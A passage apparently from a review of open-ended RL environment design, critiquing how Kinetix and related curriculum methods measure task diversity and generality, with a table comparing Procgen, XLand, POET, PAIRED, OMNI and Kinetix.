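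The 2026 study of task diversity measures diversity by the number of Kinetix levels, which it varies from 1 to 65,536. A larger pool from the same generator will usually contain more kinds of level, but once the pool includes all the common kinds, most added levels will be more examples of those kinds.

An "unsupervised" method can still depend on human choices, even though nobody labels the data. In Kinetix, SFL relies on a success rate that comes from a human-written rule about green, blue and red shapes. People also chose the formula that turns the success rate into a score. It would be more useful to describe which decisions the algorithm made and which were made for it.

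Researchers can also overestimate an agent's generality by testing only on levels that people find natural. *DiscoGen* describes the aim in Kinetix as generalising to "interesting, human-designed problems". That is a reasonable aim for an agent that people want to use, but an agent could solve a level with a familiar vehicle and fail on one with an equally simple machine that nobody would think to draw. Matthews and colleagues partly address this with fixed sets of 1,000 random levels at each size, on which performance rose steadily. But those levels come from the training generator, so they share its biases. A second generator with different construction rules would provide levels that are neither familiar to people nor typical of training.

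### Six systems compared

The entries for OMNI describe its main experiment in Crafter, and those for POET describe the original version.

| Decision | Procgen | XLand | POET | PAIRED | OMNI | Kinetix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may vary | Layout and art within 16 games | Terrain, objects, goals, other players | Five terrain features | Walls, start and goal | Task, from a written list | Shapes, joints, motors, thrusters |
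| Base distribution | Hand-written generators | Spread over chosen game and terrain properties | Mutations, starting from flat ground | Placements by a trained adversary | 15 chosen tasks plus repeats and impossible ones | Hand-written random generator |
| Reward | Separate rules for each game | 1 per step while the goal holds | Forward movement minus penalties | Reaching the goal, with a speed bonus | Completing the task | Green touches blue, not red |
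| Admission | Every generated level | Not mastered, but better than chance | Score between 50 and 300 | None; adversary seeks high regret | Weighted by learning progress | Trivial levels removed, then highest learnability |
| What counts as new | A new seed | Competitiveness, balance, terrain features | Distance between feature values | No separate measure | A language model's judgement | No separate measure |
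| Testing | New seeds, same generator | Unseen games and 42 hand-written tasks | Courses it had generated and solved | Human-designed mazes | The same task list | 74 hand-designed levels |
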